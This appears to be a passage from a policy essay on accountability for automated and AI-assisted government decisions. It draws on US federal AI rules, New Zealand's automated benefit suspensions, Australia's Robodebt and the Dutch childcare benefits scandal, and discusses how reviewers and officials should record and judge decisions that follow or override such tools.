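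American federal agencies have had to act sooner. The White House budget office's memo M-25-21, from April 2025, requires them to test high-impact systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them and train staff. Where appropriate, agencies must also give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memo does not bind state courts or counties, so it does not cover Allegheny County's tool.

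Each agency decides which of its own systems are high-impact. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* reports that in 2025 the Department of Veterans Affairs gave this label to 59% of its AI uses, the Justice Department to 36% and the Department of Homeland Security to 23%. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave it to two of nearly 450, neither of them yet in operation.

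These departments use AI for different purposes, so the shares need not match. But one change at HHS is hard to assess from outside. In 2024, HHS listed a tool as safety-impacting that sorted reports about the safety of children released from its care and recommended which to handle first. A very similar entry in 2025 mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. HHS concluded that this output was not a principal basis for decisions. That may be right if staff read every report anyway, but if they use the extracted data to choose which report to open, an omission could delay help for a child.

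If a test depends on how much a tool influences decisions, agencies have a reason to play that influence down, as Austria's employment service did when critics objected to its algorithm. Publishing an explanation for each classification would help. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advises organisations preparing for the AI Act to keep an approved written record of why a system is or isn't high-risk, because an unwritten opinion is hard to defend.

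### Automated welfare decisions in New Zealand

New Zealand's new law concerns automated decisions, not recommendations. The Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) defines automated decisions as those made without substantial human involvement. Software can continue a benefit if the client confirms that the ministry's information is correct, and can suspend it if the client does not reply in time. The ministry's chief executive signed its *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), which approved both uses for two benefits paid to people raising children whose parents cannot.

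The ministry can publicly identify who approved the system, which is more than many agencies offer. The New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act 2026* also requires it to consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission on a standard for automation, which must address seven topics, including bias, transparency and human oversight. Clients can take the result of a benefit review to a review committee and then to an appeal authority or the courts. But the software will not detect that a client failed to reply because they were in hospital, and an appeal comes after the payment has stopped.

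In the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), the responsible minister promised to automate only straightforward decisions that require no discretion. But the law grants a wider power, which the ministry describes as covering "any decision" under the specified provisions. A later government could therefore automate more difficult decisions without necessarily returning to Parliament. The Privacy Commissioner's office supported the stronger safeguards but remained concerned about the breadth of the power.

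### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

In *Maxim Institute report should be wake up call for Govt*, the PSA, New Zealand's largest public service union, compared the law to Australia's Robodebt scheme, which also consisted largely of automated decisions. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency compared the income people reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not supply payslips, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

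Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months with no income. The software would spread the earnings evenly over the year and count A$500 a fortnight as undeclared income while the student was on benefits. This calculation involved no prediction, and in the scheme's most automated phase no official had to check a debt before the agency demanded the money. The method had no legal basis, whereas New Zealand's Parliament has expressly authorised automatic suspensions.

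Members of an Australian tribunal began overturning these debts in 2017. The government did not appeal, so no higher court ruled on the method, and the agency kept sending similar demands to other people. The tribunal ruled for individual claimants but did not hold the people who ran the scheme to account. In 2019 the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court, and in 2020 it agreed to refund A$721 million on 470,000 debts.

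Individuals answered much later. In 2023 a royal commission criticised former ministers and senior officials and, in a sealed chapter of its report, referred several people for possible civil or criminal action. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had broken the code of conduct.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved both automated recommendations and official decisions. The tax authority used a model to score applications, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications but, according to a 2021 Amnesty International report, were not given the reasons for the scores. Other families came under suspicion without the model, through investigations of childminding agencies.

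A harsh reading of the law, which better software would not have changed, then made the consequences far worse. Parents who could not prove that they had paid a small part of the childcare costs often had to repay the entire benefit. The Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld this approach until 2019.

The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary committee condemned the treatment of parents, though the same prime minister led the next government. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The state promised affected parents at least €30,000 each.

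In 2017, Colleen Taylor, an Australian compliance officer, told the head of the department about incorrect debts. The same year, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the Dutch tax authority, wrote that the authority had acted unlawfully and should compensate parents. Neither had the power to stop the practices they had warned about.

These inquiries did reach senior people, so front-line staff do not always take the blame for a system's errors. But the inquiries followed years of complaints from very many people. A family harmed by a single bad recommendation has to rely on an ordinary complaint, appeal or lawsuit, because one case will not lead to a royal commission.

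### What a reviewer needs to see

To judge each person's contribution, a reviewer needs to know what the system showed, what the official knew, what reasons the official gave and what happened afterwards. In the case of the missed child, a copy of the screen would show whether the tool had warned that records were missing. A note of the call would show whether the teacher had mentioned the move. If the note is blank, the reviewer can't tell whether the teacher didn't mention the move or the screener ignored it.

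The official should write down the reasons before the outcome is known. After a child is injured, a caller's remark about moving house looks like an obvious warning, although thousands of other callers may have said the same about families that were fine. Standard text generated by software, such as eCAT's text for disability claims, is a poor substitute because it may omit the facts that made the case unusual.

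Agencies also have to keep these records long enough to compare recommendations with what happened. The AI Act will require them to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, according to INNOQ's *Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. A tool like Allegheny County's predicts removal from home within two years, so an agency that kept its logs for only six months would often delete them before it knew whether the prediction was right. Other laws may require longer storage, but an agency that wants to learn from its mistakes should keep the logs for at least the period its tool's predictions cover.

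Records must also be searchable. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits*, New Zealand's ministry wrongly suspended some benefits after a 2025 law change but could not count the people affected because the information was in individual files. An agency in that position can correct the cases of people who complain but will struggle to find the others.

Good records can also discourage honesty. An official who writes "I had doubts but followed the tool" creates evidence that a lawyer or manager may later use against them. If staff expect punishment for such notes, they will write fewer of them, and the agency will learn less about when the tool goes wrong.

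### The official's own exposure

An official can get into trouble for following a bad recommendation or for overriding a good one. The consequences depend on the job. American judges are immune from claims for damages over their judicial decisions, so a judge who sets bail mostly risks criticism or losing an election. Doctors can face a disciplinary tribunal, which, as Bovens explains, examines how far the individual's own performance met professional standards. Saying that the computer recommended a treatment is therefore only a partial defence, because the tribunal can still ask whether a competent doctor would have noticed that the recommendation did not fit the patient.

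The same standard should protect an official whose sensible override turns out badly. Suppose a screener overrides 50 recommendations to investigate, each time because reassuring information lowers the chance of a serious case to 7%. Each override is correct by the earlier 10% standard. Yet if the cases are unrelated, the chance that at least one is serious is 1 − 0.93⁵⁰, or about 97%. A county that disciplined screeners whenever an override ended badly would eventually discipline almost everyone who regularly made sensible overrides.

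Following the tool carries a similar risk. If a screener accepts 50 recommendations to dismiss a report, and each report has a 2% chance of being serious, the chance that at least one is serious is about 64%. But when a dismissed report turns out to be serious, the screener can point to the recommendation.

An agency can still act on a pattern. On average, 3.5 of the 50 overridden reports would be serious. If ten were, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, and a supervisor should look at the notes. The supervisor could start by finding out what the screener had misunderstood, since threats do not reliably improve performance. The veterans' hospitals that VHA threatened with extra oversight completed fewer case reviews than the others. From December 2027, a European agency that punished every unlucky override would also struggle to show that its staff had the authority and support that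 Article 26 requires.
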